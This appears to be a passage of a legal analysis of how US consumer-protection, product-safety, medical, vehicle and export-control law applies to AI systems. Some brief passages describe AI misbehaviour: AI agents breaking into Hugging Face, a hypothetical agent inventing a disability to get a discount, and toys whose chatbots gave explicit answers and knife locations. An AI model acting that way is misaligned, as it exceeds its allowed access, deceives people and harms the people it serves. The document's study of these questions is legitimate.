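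The best precedent for applying the ban on unfair business practices to a new technology is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers as readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use basic firewalls.

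Wyndham argued, as the tobacco companies had, that if section 5 already covered data security, Congress's separate laws on it for credit reports, banks and children's websites would have been pointless. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed because those later laws did things that section 5 does not, such as requiring the FTC to write rules or sparing it from having to prove injury. The court also rejected the claim that only the hackers were to blame, because a company can be responsible for harm by others that it should have foreseen.

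Wyndham warned that if the FTC won, the agency could sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The court answered that a supermarket that left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell should hardly be immune.

This is close to the support that premise 4 of the argument requires from consumer law. The statute's general wording covered a practice that nobody had in mind in 1938, and the existence of narrower statutes did not remove the FTC's power over it. An AI company would probably add a major questions argument today, but the FTC could answer that it has brought data security cases for more than twenty years. The case is especially relevant to misuse of AI because Wyndham was accused of making it easy for someone else to commit a crime. However, the court decided only that the FTC's suit could go ahead, and Wyndham later settled.

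The FTC lost *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a document with personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security company found and downloaded the document. The FTC then ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonable" data security programme.

The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but it struck down the FTC's order because the order did not prohibit any specific conduct. The order required LabMD to completely overhaul its data security to meet a standard of reasonableness. No court could enforce that standard, since a judge asked to punish a violation would have to invent the details. The judges also thought that an unfairness case needs a basis in an established source of law, such as the common law of negligence.

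The two decisions are compatible, because *Wyndham* supports coverage and *LabMD* limits only what kind of order the Commission can issue. An order to "make the model reasonably safe" would be vulnerable for the same reason as the order in *LabMD*. An order to keep records of what an AI agent does, test each release against a named list of hazards and switch off a specific feature would be much easier to defend. The Commission has made its data security orders more specific since 2018. Because AI developers do not agree on what safety measures are adequate, writing a specific order will often be the hardest part of the case.

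### How likely is "likely"?

A company can violate section 5 before anyone is hurt if its practice is "likely" to cause substantial injury. For most worries about AI, "likely" is the most important word in the Act, and its meaning is unsettled.

In the LabMD case, the FTC's administrative judge dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that any patient came to harm. He read "likely" in section 5 to mean probable. The commissioners reversed him in 2016, holding that exposing medical data was itself an injury and that a practice could also be unfair if the possible harm was large but improbable. The D.C. Circuit had accepted nearly the same reasoning for lead in petrol. But Congress had written "likely" into section 5, and when the Eleventh Circuit suspended the commissioners' order later that year, it doubted that the word could cover improbable harm. Its final ruling in 2018 left the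 question open.

An older case about tractors helps the Commission. In *International Harvester* (1984), the Commission considered a defect that could make hot fuel spurt from the tank. Over several decades, at least one person had died and eleven had been burned among the users of about 1.3 million tractors. The risk to any one farmer was tiny, but the Commission still found the company's failure to give a proper warning unfair, because the injuries were severe and a warning cost little.

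In its case against Rytr, the FTC applied the word "likely" to a general AI tool. Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, including drafting emails, song lyrics and, from April 2021, customer reviews. A user typed a few keywords and chose a tone, and the tool produced a review, often with specific details the user had not supplied. Twenty-four subscribers each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. In September 2024 the Commission voted three to two to accept a settlement with a 20-year order banning Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews.

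The majority claimed that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others, and that offering the tool was unfair because it was likely to produce a large number of fake reviews. But the complaint did not identify any review that anyone had posted.

Ferguson disputed the first claim. He argued that companies had been held liable for supplying the means of deception only when their product was false in itself, such as cotton labelled as wool, or had no honest use, whereas a writing tool has honest uses. On the majority's theory, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would also be breaking the law. He compared Rytr to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1984 because people could use it without infringing copyright.

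Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, argued that the majority had only speculated about injury and had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a person reviewing a dog shampoo might read a draft that mentioned shedding, remember that their dog had in fact shed more, and write a more useful review.

Holyoak and Ferguson were right that the Commission should have looked for a published review, and a ban on every review tool was broader than the evidence justified. But their account of the heavy users is hard to believe, because it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need 10,000 reviews, and the dissents do not offer a convincing one. A limit on the number of reviews per customer would not have affected the shampoo buyer and would have stopped most of the likely fraud.

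In December 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the Commission set the order aside with Rytr's consent, reporting a 2–0 vote. According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC dismissal of settlement with AI company signals shift in enforcement focus* (2026), the Commission reasoned that the tool was not inherently deceptive and that nothing showed Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using particular reviews unlawfully. CFO Dive quotes the Commission's conclusion that the complaint failed to show that the service "causes or is likely to cause any injury to consumers". The FTC's *Rytr Order* also gave the policy reason that the 2024 order "unduly burdens AI innovation" and conflicted with the President's AI plans.

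No court ever ruled on Rytr, so neither of the FTC's positions binds a judge. Companies can use the reversal mainly to predict how this Commission will exercise its discretion. Hogan Lovells expects the Commission to demand evidence of consumer harm before it calls a product unfair, particularly one with both lawful and unlawful uses (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025). Nearly every general-purpose AI model has both kinds of use.

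Whether section 5 can prevent AI harms depends on which meaning of "likely" prevails. Suppose tests show that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations about medicines, and people have ten million such conversations a week. No single user is likely to get a dangerous answer, but about a hundred will each week. *International Harvester* supports counting injuries across all users, which would let the FTC act on the test results alone. On a stricter reading, the FTC would have to find an injured customer before it could act.

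If a model has a one percent chance of helping someone make a biological weapon, however, adding up users does not make that rare catastrophe probable. Only the reading the commissioners adopted in 2016, in which severity makes up for low probability, would cover it, and the Eleventh Circuit doubted that reading.

### When the company's own agents do the damage

Ferguson's Commission became more aggressive in 2026. Late that summer, AI agents that OpenAI had failed to isolate properly broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. At an event on 25 September, according to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson said that it was not the time for new AI laws and that existing laws should be tried first. He rejected the idea that an agent's independence protects the company behind it, arguing that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about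 the tool.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation began in the summer. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

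This is more consistent with the Rytr dissent than it looks. Rytr's customers decided what to do with their drafts, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Cases in between are harder. Suppose a consumer asks an agent to find the cheapest train ticket, and the agent invents a disability to get a discount. The consumer did not ask for fraud, and the developer did not know about the trip. Under Ferguson's comparison with a tool, the blame would fall on the consumer, who gave the instruction.

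The Federal Trade Commission has been slower with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain, among other things, how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it demand such reports without accusing a company of breaking the law. These orders usually lead to a staff report, which DLA Piper (2025) warned can take years.

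In June 2026, before the report was published, Ferguson said that it could give lawmakers the evidence they need to write new laws and would also guide the Commission's enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The report still appears not to have come out. If he expects a study of chatbots to inform legislation, he presumably does not think section 5 is enough on its own to deal with them.

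Curi also reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the October subpoenas, alleging that it violated consumer protection laws by misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Most states have their own version of section 5, and many allow penalties for a first violation.

### Cloned voices and a law from 1991

The clearest example of an old consumer law covering AI is a ruling by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is "artificial"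 under the Act.

A computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, even though Congress had cruder machines in mind in 1991. The FCC did not have to find voice cloning dangerous, because Congress had already made lack of consent the test. Justice Stevens gave "any air pollutant" the same kind of reading, but the FCC's case had much lower stakes and left almost nothing to dispute.

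The ruling now carries less formal weight. Many trial judges used to treat the FCC's interpretations of the Act as binding, because another statute requires challenges to FCC orders to go directly to the appeals courts. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a trial judge in a civil enforcement case must interpret the Act independently, with appropriate respect for the agency's view. A defendant can therefore once again argue that cloned voices are not "artificial" under the Act.

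That argument should usually fail, because the statute's text supports the FCC's reading on its own. The law is less clear when a live human caller uses software to sound like someone else. A person is choosing every word, so a judge might well disagree with the agency.

Unlike section 5, the 1991 Act lets people who get unlawful calls sue the caller. They can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully, so enforcement does not depend on an agency's willingness to act. But the Act only covers telephone calls, so it does not apply to the same cloned voice in an online video. Even for the New Hampshire calls, the FCC used a different law to fine the political consultant responsible $6 million for faking the caller's number.

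### What the FTC can do to a company that loses

Section 5 is weakest on premise 6 of the argument, that an agency's powers fit the harms. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to the Senate, the Commission described itself as "a cop on the beat", but it usually can't issue a fine for a first offence.

Civil penalties, which were just over $53,000 per violation in 2025, apply mainly when a company breaks an FTC rule or an existing order. They can also apply if the company knew that the Commission had already condemned the same practice in a contested case against someone else. New AI practices will rarely meet that condition because there has been no earlier case, so a developer that harms consumers in a new way may face a lighter sanction than one that repeats a practice the Commission has already condemned.

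The Commission used to make up for this by asking federal courts to order companies to repay their customers. It relied on section 13(b), which lets a court grant "a permanent injunction". For about four decades, judges read this to allow orders to pay money as well. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which concerned a payday lender that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that it does not. Congress had written a separate section on compensation with stricter conditions, and those conditions would make little sense if the Commission could avoid them by using section 13(b).

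Ferguson wants Congress to reverse that decision. *FTC oversight hearing* (2026) reports that, at a Senate hearing in April 2026, he called restoring the power "one of the highest returns on investment Congress could make". He cited a case about people who had distributed intimate images without consent, a practice that the Take It Down Act now partly addresses. The Commission had won an order to stop them but could not get what would have been millions of dollars for the victims. His position complicates the claim that no new statute is needed, because the most prominent official arguing for using existing consumer law on AI also says that Congress needs to fix that law, although the change he wants is not specific to AI.

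Rules could solve part of the problem, because breaking a rule can lead to penalties and compensation. But the Commission cannot use the ordinary procedure for most consumer protection rules. Since 1975 it has had to offer a hearing at which people may be able to cross-examine witnesses. In 1980, after the Commission tried to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, Congress added more restrictions, including an extra notice before each proposal. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) notes that the Washington Post accused the Commission of becoming a "great national nanny", and describes the AI accuracy proposal as a return to that role.

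Even an uncontroversial FTC rule is slow to make. The ban on impersonating businesses and government agencies, which covers scammers who use AI, took from December 2021 to April 2024. The FTC must also have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent before it proposes a rule against it. This requirement is sensible for false advertising, but it makes rulemaking nearly useless against a danger that has yet to appear. EPA, by contrast, could regulate pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger people.

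An injured customer cannot make the Commission bring a case, and has no right to sue under section 5 directly.

The Act may not cover some victims, because Section 5(n) requires injury "to consumers", a word the Act does not define. Courts have read the word broadly. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), an appeals court upheld an unfairness case against a website that sold people's private telephone records, although the victims had never dealt with the site. The Commission has also protected small businesses as consumers. It could therefore argue that Hugging Face's users, and perhaps the company itself, are consumers under Section 5(n).

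It is harder to describe the victims as consumers when an AI agent disables a power station, or when people die from a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help. They are consumers in the sense that everybody buys things. But if that were enough, the word "consumer" would not limit the FTC's authority, and the agency would be claiming responsibility for national security under a law about trade. A court would very likely treat that claim as a major question. The Commission might have to rely on a deception claim instead, suing the developer for overstating its safeguards to subscribers, most of whom would not have been harmed.

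## Product safety law and AI

The FTC can sue over a chatbot without first classifying it, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can act only if the chatbot is a "consumer product". The CPSC's authority over AI under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 therefore depends on a definition, as EPA's authority over greenhouse gases did. The definition clearly covers a heater or a toy with AI inside it, but probably not a chatbot that people use through a web browser.

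### What counts as an "article"

The Act defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" produced or distributed for consumers to buy or use at home, at school, "in recreation, or otherwise". The full definition appears in *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), a compilation of the statute by CPSC staff. Its list of exclusions covers motor vehicles, aircraft, food, drugs, medical devices and other goods, most of which have their own regulators, but does not include software.

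Much of this wording is broad, including the word "any", which the Supreme Court relied on heavily in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the definition also covers things that people lease or get as promotional gifts, so a chatbot would not be excluded for being free. Courts have said that they should read the definition liberally because the Act exists to protect people from unsafe products.

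The difficulty is the word "article". "Any" widens the range of articles the Act covers, but does not extend the Act to things that aren't articles. The D.C. Circuit has interpreted the phrase to mean "a distinct article of commerce" or a component of one. That helps with some disputes about parts, but does little to settle whether software is an article, because it uses the word without defining it.

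The best precedent against treating software as an article is a trade law case, *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015). A company designed teeth aligners in Pakistan and sent the digital models to Texas, where an affiliate printed them. The commission can block imports of "articles" that infringe patents, and it claimed that this power covered the models. The Federal Circuit held, two to one, that "articles" means material things, which excludes data sent electronically.

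Medical device law, by contrast, supports the view that software can be an "article". Its definition of a device also ends in that word, and the FDA has long regulated some software as a device in its own right. Congress amended the definition in 2016 to exclude certain software, which would have been pointless if software could never be an article.

The trade case is probably the better guide to the Consumer Product Safety Act. Much of the Act concerns labels, inspections, imports, and the repair or replacement of goods, which suggests that Congress had physical objects in mind. That alone would not be decisive, since Congress did not have carbon dioxide from cars in mind when it wrote the Clean Air Act. But carbon dioxide is plainly a "substance or matter," while calling a chatbot an "article" stretches the word somewhat.

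### From a heater to a chatbot

An AI-controlled heater is the easiest case because the heater is an article and its software is a component part. CPSC already oversees recalls of ordinary smart heaters. CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) announced refunds for about 512,500 heaters whose wireless controls created a risk of overheating. A few months earlier, CPSC's *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2024) covered about 99,400 heaters that could switch themselves on. Atomi knew of one such incident and no injuries. Product safety law can therefore respond to a risk before anyone gets hurt, which is less certain under the FTC's ban on unfair practices.

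A software update can also fix a recalled product. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms with a feature that let people silence them by waving. Activity near the alarm during a real fire could delay the sound, according to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014). Nest fixed the alarms with an electronic update. CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* (2023) describes a recall of 300,000 boards after four deaths. The boards could stop balancing the rider when pushed past their limits. For the newer models, the company offered a software update that makes the board buzz as a warning, according to AP's *All Onewheel Electric Skateboards Recalled*.

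An AI toy is also an article, and its chatbot is a component. The doubt about toys concerns the kind of injury that counts.

Product safety law is harder to apply to a phone app. If the app controls a heater, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can at least act against the heater. CPSC's *Status Report on the Internet of Things (IoT) and Consumer Product Safety* (2019) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that falls downstairs onto a small child because of another company's badly designed app. CPSC could seek a recall of the vacuum cleaner, but its power over the app's developer is less clear.

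Suppose instead that the app is an AI fitness coach that recommends a dangerous exercise. The phone is a consumer product, but its manufacturer did not make or sell the app. If everything a phone can run were a component of the phone, the Act would cover nearly all consumer software, and a court would want better evidence that Congress intended this. The agency could also argue that the app is itself an article. That argument is not hopeless, since the app is a distinct thing that people download and sometimes pay for, but *ClearCorrect* weighs against it.

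The case for coverage is weakest for a chatbot used in a browser. The model runs on the company's computers and sends back text, so the user never receives a copy of it. This looks more like a service than the sale or delivery of a product.

If the same model gave the same dangerous answer through a stuffed panda, a phone app and a website, CPSC would have clear jurisdiction only over the panda. Coverage under the Consumer Product Safety Act depends on the product that delivers the answer, whereas the Clean Air Act treats methane as the same pollutant wherever it comes from.

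CPSC's staff have drawn a similar line. The 2019 report describes the Internet of Things (everyday devices with internet connections) as an "enabling technology" rather than a consumer product. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) acknowledges that no statute authorises the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but concludes that the agency has authority over consumer products that contain AI. The commissioners did not adopt either report.

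Staff were more worried about products that change after sale. The 2019 report calls this "hazardization". For example, an update to a connected gas range might disable the software that limits its temperature. A system that learns from its user could become unsafe even without an update, so a test at the time of sale may reveal little about how safe the product is a year later.

### Talking toys and physical injury

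In November 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places in a house where there might be knives and explained how to light a match. The toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the flagged toys from sale, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Unlike a recall, this does not address toys that have already been sold.

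CPSC had explained its position nine months earlier, when its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, replied on 13 February to a letter from three Democratic senators. The January letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, asked what the agency was doing about AI toys and whether it needed more authority from Congress. According to the summary in Retail Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026), Feldman wrote that the agency deals with foreseeable risks of physical injury and has no authority to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm.

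Three days later Feldman (2026), in *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, told toy makers that CPSC is "not a content regulator". But he said it has "clear and sufficient statutory authority" over toys, including AI toys, that present an unreasonable risk of physical injury. He said the agency's data contained no evidence so far that AI in toys had injured children.

The Act defines "risk of injury" as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness", without using the word "physical". Lawyers sometimes use "personal injury" for psychological harm, and depression is an illness, so the text could support a broader view than Feldman's.

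A court would probably still agree with him about purely emotional harm. He says CPSC has always interpreted "injury" to mean physical injury, and judges give weight to an agency's consistent interpretation even though they no longer defer to it. If CPSC began to regulate how products affect people's moods, it would also invite a major questions challenge.

Feldman also excluded physical harm that is "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". This seems aimed at the child who burns down a shed after a toy explains how to light a match. The manufacturer would say that the child, not the toy, lit the match. But even under Feldman's wording, CPSC could reasonably treat the match instructions as a defect, because talking is part of a talking toy's operation and a company that sells to small children should expect some of them to do what the toy suggests.

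The 2019 staff report considered a similar case, in which a faulty update to a GPS watch leads someone into a hazardous area, where they fall. Staff said the device had "facilitated" the injury without directly causing it. They presented such cases as a challenge for the agency and did not suggest that the Act excluded them.

Some legislators have responded to the gap with bills. In Maryland, a bipartisan group proposed a law in February 2026 that would ban sexual, violent or emotionally manipulative output from AI toys and make companies assess the toys before sale. In Congress, Senator Tammy Duckworth drafted a more modest bill, the U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026). It would order a study of "physical, mental, emotional, and social injury" from AI toys, then a joint plan from the FTC and CPSC within two years of enactment.

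If Congress passed Duckworth's bill after hearing Feldman disclaim authority over emotional harm, a toy company could argue, as the tobacco companies did, that Congress had legislated on that understanding. The argument would be fairly weak, because in 2007 the Supreme Court saw no conflict between studying a problem and regulating it. It would be much stronger if Congress passed a detailed law on AI toys and put the FTC alone in charge of it.

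### Standards and recalls

For products the CPSC covers, its strongest everyday tool is the recall. The Act requires companies to report dangerous defects to the agency, which can order them to repair, replace or refund a product that creates a substantial hazard. The agency generally has to hold a hearing first, so it usually negotiates a voluntary recall instead. Feldman counted a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025.

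CPSC finds it much harder to set rules in advance. Since 1981 it has generally had to defer to industry's voluntary standards. It can impose a mandatory rule only if the voluntary standard would not adequately reduce the risk, or if too few companies are likely to comply. The Congressional Research Service counted about 40 mandatory rules and bans between 1972 and 2018, most from before the 1981 change. Makers of AI appliances could therefore avoid a federal rule by writing an adequate standard of their own and following it.

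Toys are an exception. Congress made the industry's main toy standard mandatory in 2008, and updates to it can also become binding. If the committee that writes the standard added tests for AI, CPSC could enforce them without its usual procedure. But Feldman has asked the industry to keep its standards consistent with his interpretation of the statute, so this route is unlikely to produce tests for sexual or manipulative conversation.

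### Driving software

Federal law covers AI more firmly in cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which requires manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects and fix them for free. The Act counts "any system, part, or component" of a vehicle as equipment, and a defect can be in the vehicle's "performance". In 2016 NHTSA announced that it considers software, including later updates, to be equipment.

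Tesla and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have both recalled vehicles because of how their software drives:

| Company and date | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, February 2022 | 53,822 | Could roll through stop signs |
| Tesla, February 2023 | 362,758 | Could break traffic rules at junctions, for example by going straight on from a turn-only lane |
| Tesla, December 2023 | About 2 million | Did too little to keep drivers attentive while the car steered itself |
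| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup truck under tow, which two taxis then hit |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Could hit poles, as one taxi had done |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Could drive past stopped school buses |

The remedy each time was a software update. Waymo had installed the fixes before it filed the two 2025 recalls, so the filings mainly put the problems and repairs on the public record.

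In these cases, federal product safety law treats an AI system's decisions as defects. If a Waymo taxi passes a school bus because its software made a bad choice, the company has to correct the problem even though nothing in the car broke. The software is part of a car, so regulators don't need to decide whether it is an "article".

However, the Vehicle Safety Act does not require NHTSA's approval before a company releases new driving software. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA usually gets involved after something has gone wrong on the road. A software update may also fail to solve the problem. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis in the 2023 Autopilot case but carried out the recall. In April 2024 the agency opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, after crashes involving cars that had received it.

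### Medical software

The FDA has the strongest tool of the three agencies, because companies generally need its permission before selling a new medical device that poses more than a low risk. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. By late 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, many of them for reading medical images.

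Congress narrowed this power in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The definition of a device no longer includes several kinds of software, among them:

- software for running a clinic or hospital, such as billing and scheduling systems
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease
- some software that advises doctors, if they can check the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on the software

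The third exclusion does not apply to software that advises patients or analyses medical images. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors. For example, it said it would generally not enforce device requirements against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense.

Whether a therapy chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what the company promises. If the company advertises it as a treatment for depression, it is very likely a device. If the company offers the same chatbot for "stress and everyday wellbeing", it has a good argument for the lifestyle exclusion. A general-purpose chatbot that millions of people use as a therapist is even harder to regulate, because its developer can say it never intended that use. The FDA could cite the developer's design and marketing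 as evidence of intent, but it would be extending its usual approach to a very large new class of products.

When the FDA asked outside advisers in November 2025 how to evaluate mental health devices that use generative AI, it had not authorised any. A cautious company may therefore face years of trials while a competitor sells a similar chatbot as wellness support. This rewards vague marketing and is a poor way to sort safe chatbots from dangerous ones.

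The FDA's experience also shows why coverage may not be enough. The old definition of a device covered AI software, but the law assumed that a company would seek permission for a fixed product and return if it made a significant change. That procedure is awkward for AI models that developers update often, so in 2022 Congress amended the statute to let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance.

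### When injured people sue

Injured people get compensation from manufacturers mainly through product liability law, not these statutes. Product liability comes mostly from state common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. A company can be liable if its product had a defective design, departed from its intended design or lacked an adequate warning. Because judges make much of this law, they can extend it to AI without finding that Congress or a state legislature meant to include it. A victory for an injured user would therefore be little evidence of what powers a federal agency has.

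Courts have disagreed for decades about whether information and software can be products. Many start from the idea that a product is tangible. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested in passing that software that fails to produce its intended result might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product under that state's law.

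The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character Technologies' app. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Among other things, she alleged that the app did not properly check users' ages and that its designers had made the characters seem like real people.

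In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier.

That distinction works well for a missing age check, which is a design choice whatever the characters say, but less well for dangerous advice. If a chatbot tells someone to mix bleach with acid, the company will argue that the answer is expression, like the entry in the mushroom book. The injured customer will respond that the company designed a system without a filter for poisonous mixtures. The customer can use *Garcia* to frame the claim, but the case does not settle which description is right.

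The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury heard her case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other trial judges can follow the ruling but don't have to. Later suits make similar arguments about design. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT was defective. Free speech protections and federal immunity for websites could also affect the outcome of such cases, however a court rules on product liability.

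### A bill that would declare AI a product

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and some broken promises. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable, for instance if it substantially modified the system.

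The senators' bill to declare AI a product does not prove that AI isn't one under present law, because legislators often write bills to settle a dispute or to replace fifty state rules with one. In 2007, the Supreme Court gave almost no weight to a much longer record of what Congress had declined to enact. A plaintiff also cannot cite the bill as proof that Congress considers AI a product, since a bill shows only what its sponsors want. Durbin and Hawley probably thought present law too uncertain to rely on, and the mixed rulings on software support that view.

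If the bill passed, it would answer the question in *Garcia* for the lawsuits it authorizes, but it would not necessarily change the meaning of "article" in the Consumer Product Safety Act. A chatbot developer could argue that Congress had shown it knew how to include AI and had left the older definition unchanged. To give CPSC power over chatbots used in a browser, Congress would do better to amend the definition of a consumer product directly.

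## Export law and AI models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers software and information as well as physical goods, so an AI developer cannot escape it by arguing that a model is not an "article". It also lets the Commerce Department require a licence in advance, which the FTC and CPSC cannot do. But the department can control only certain acts, mainly exports, and people abroad can use an American model while it stays on a US server. In June 2026 the department nevertheless told one company that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

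### Items, technology and exports

Four definitions in the Act, which forms part of the U.S. Code (2020), decide most questions about AI:

- An item is "a commodity, software, or technology".
- Technology includes information, in any form, that is "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item".
- An export includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". It also includes the "release or transfer" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country.
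- A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of a few protected groups, such as refugees. The term also covers foreign companies and governments.

The Act gives the department similar power over reexports, which move an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's use or user within one foreign country.

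The Act does not define "release," but regulations from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security do. A company releases technology if it lets a foreign person inspect an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or source code, or if it passes on such information in speech or writing. Releasing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export. So a company can give a foreign engineer in Boston a working copy of a program without making a deemed export, but showing her the source code may be one.

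Most licence requirements depend on a published list of items. But *AI Export Controls*, a law review note by Cremean (2025), explains that American items not on the list are still subject to rules about dangerous users and uses. The Commerce Department can apply some of these rules by sending a company an is-informed letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for a specified export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It does not publish the letters, but public restrictions often follow.

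Section 4817 of the Act requires the President to lead a process in which several departments identify emerging technologies that are "essential to the national security" (U.S. Code). The departments must consider what other countries are developing, how a control would affect American developers and whether it would work. The process must also include a public comment period (Justia). The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on the technologies identified, and can do this on an interim basis, for instance by telling a particular company that it needs a licence (LegalFix).

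This trigger is easier to meet than those in consumer and product safety law because it doesn't require proof that a consumer is likely to get hurt. The Act's statement of policy also names some of the gravest harms people fear from AI, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure. Congress wrote that the export control system must have "the flexibility to be adapted to address new threats in the future". In 2007 Justice Stevens had to infer a similar purpose from the broad wording of the Clean Air Act. But under the same policy statement, officials should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of the economic impact.

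### Weights, answers and access

An order about an AI model could target the model's weights, its answers, or any use of the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) treats these separately because the law applies differently to each.

| | Is it an item under the Act? | Does a foreign user of a hosted model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, as technology or software | No |
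| Answers | Only some of them, as technology | Yes |
| Access to the model | Not in itself | The user can send questions, but gets only the answers |

A model's weights are the easiest case. Anyone who has them can run the model, so a company that sends them to a server in Toronto has exported the model, much as if it had mailed a disk there. A company that gives them to a foreign employee in San Francisco has probably made a deemed export. The company could object that weights resemble object code because people can't read them as they read source code, but the Commerce Department classified weights as technology in 2025.

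An export control on a model's weights mainly affects the developer's foreign staff. It has no effect on ordinary customers, because they never receive the weights. Rozenshtein warns that it could keep out some of the researchers the company needs to fix the problem that worries the government, and in the long run make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

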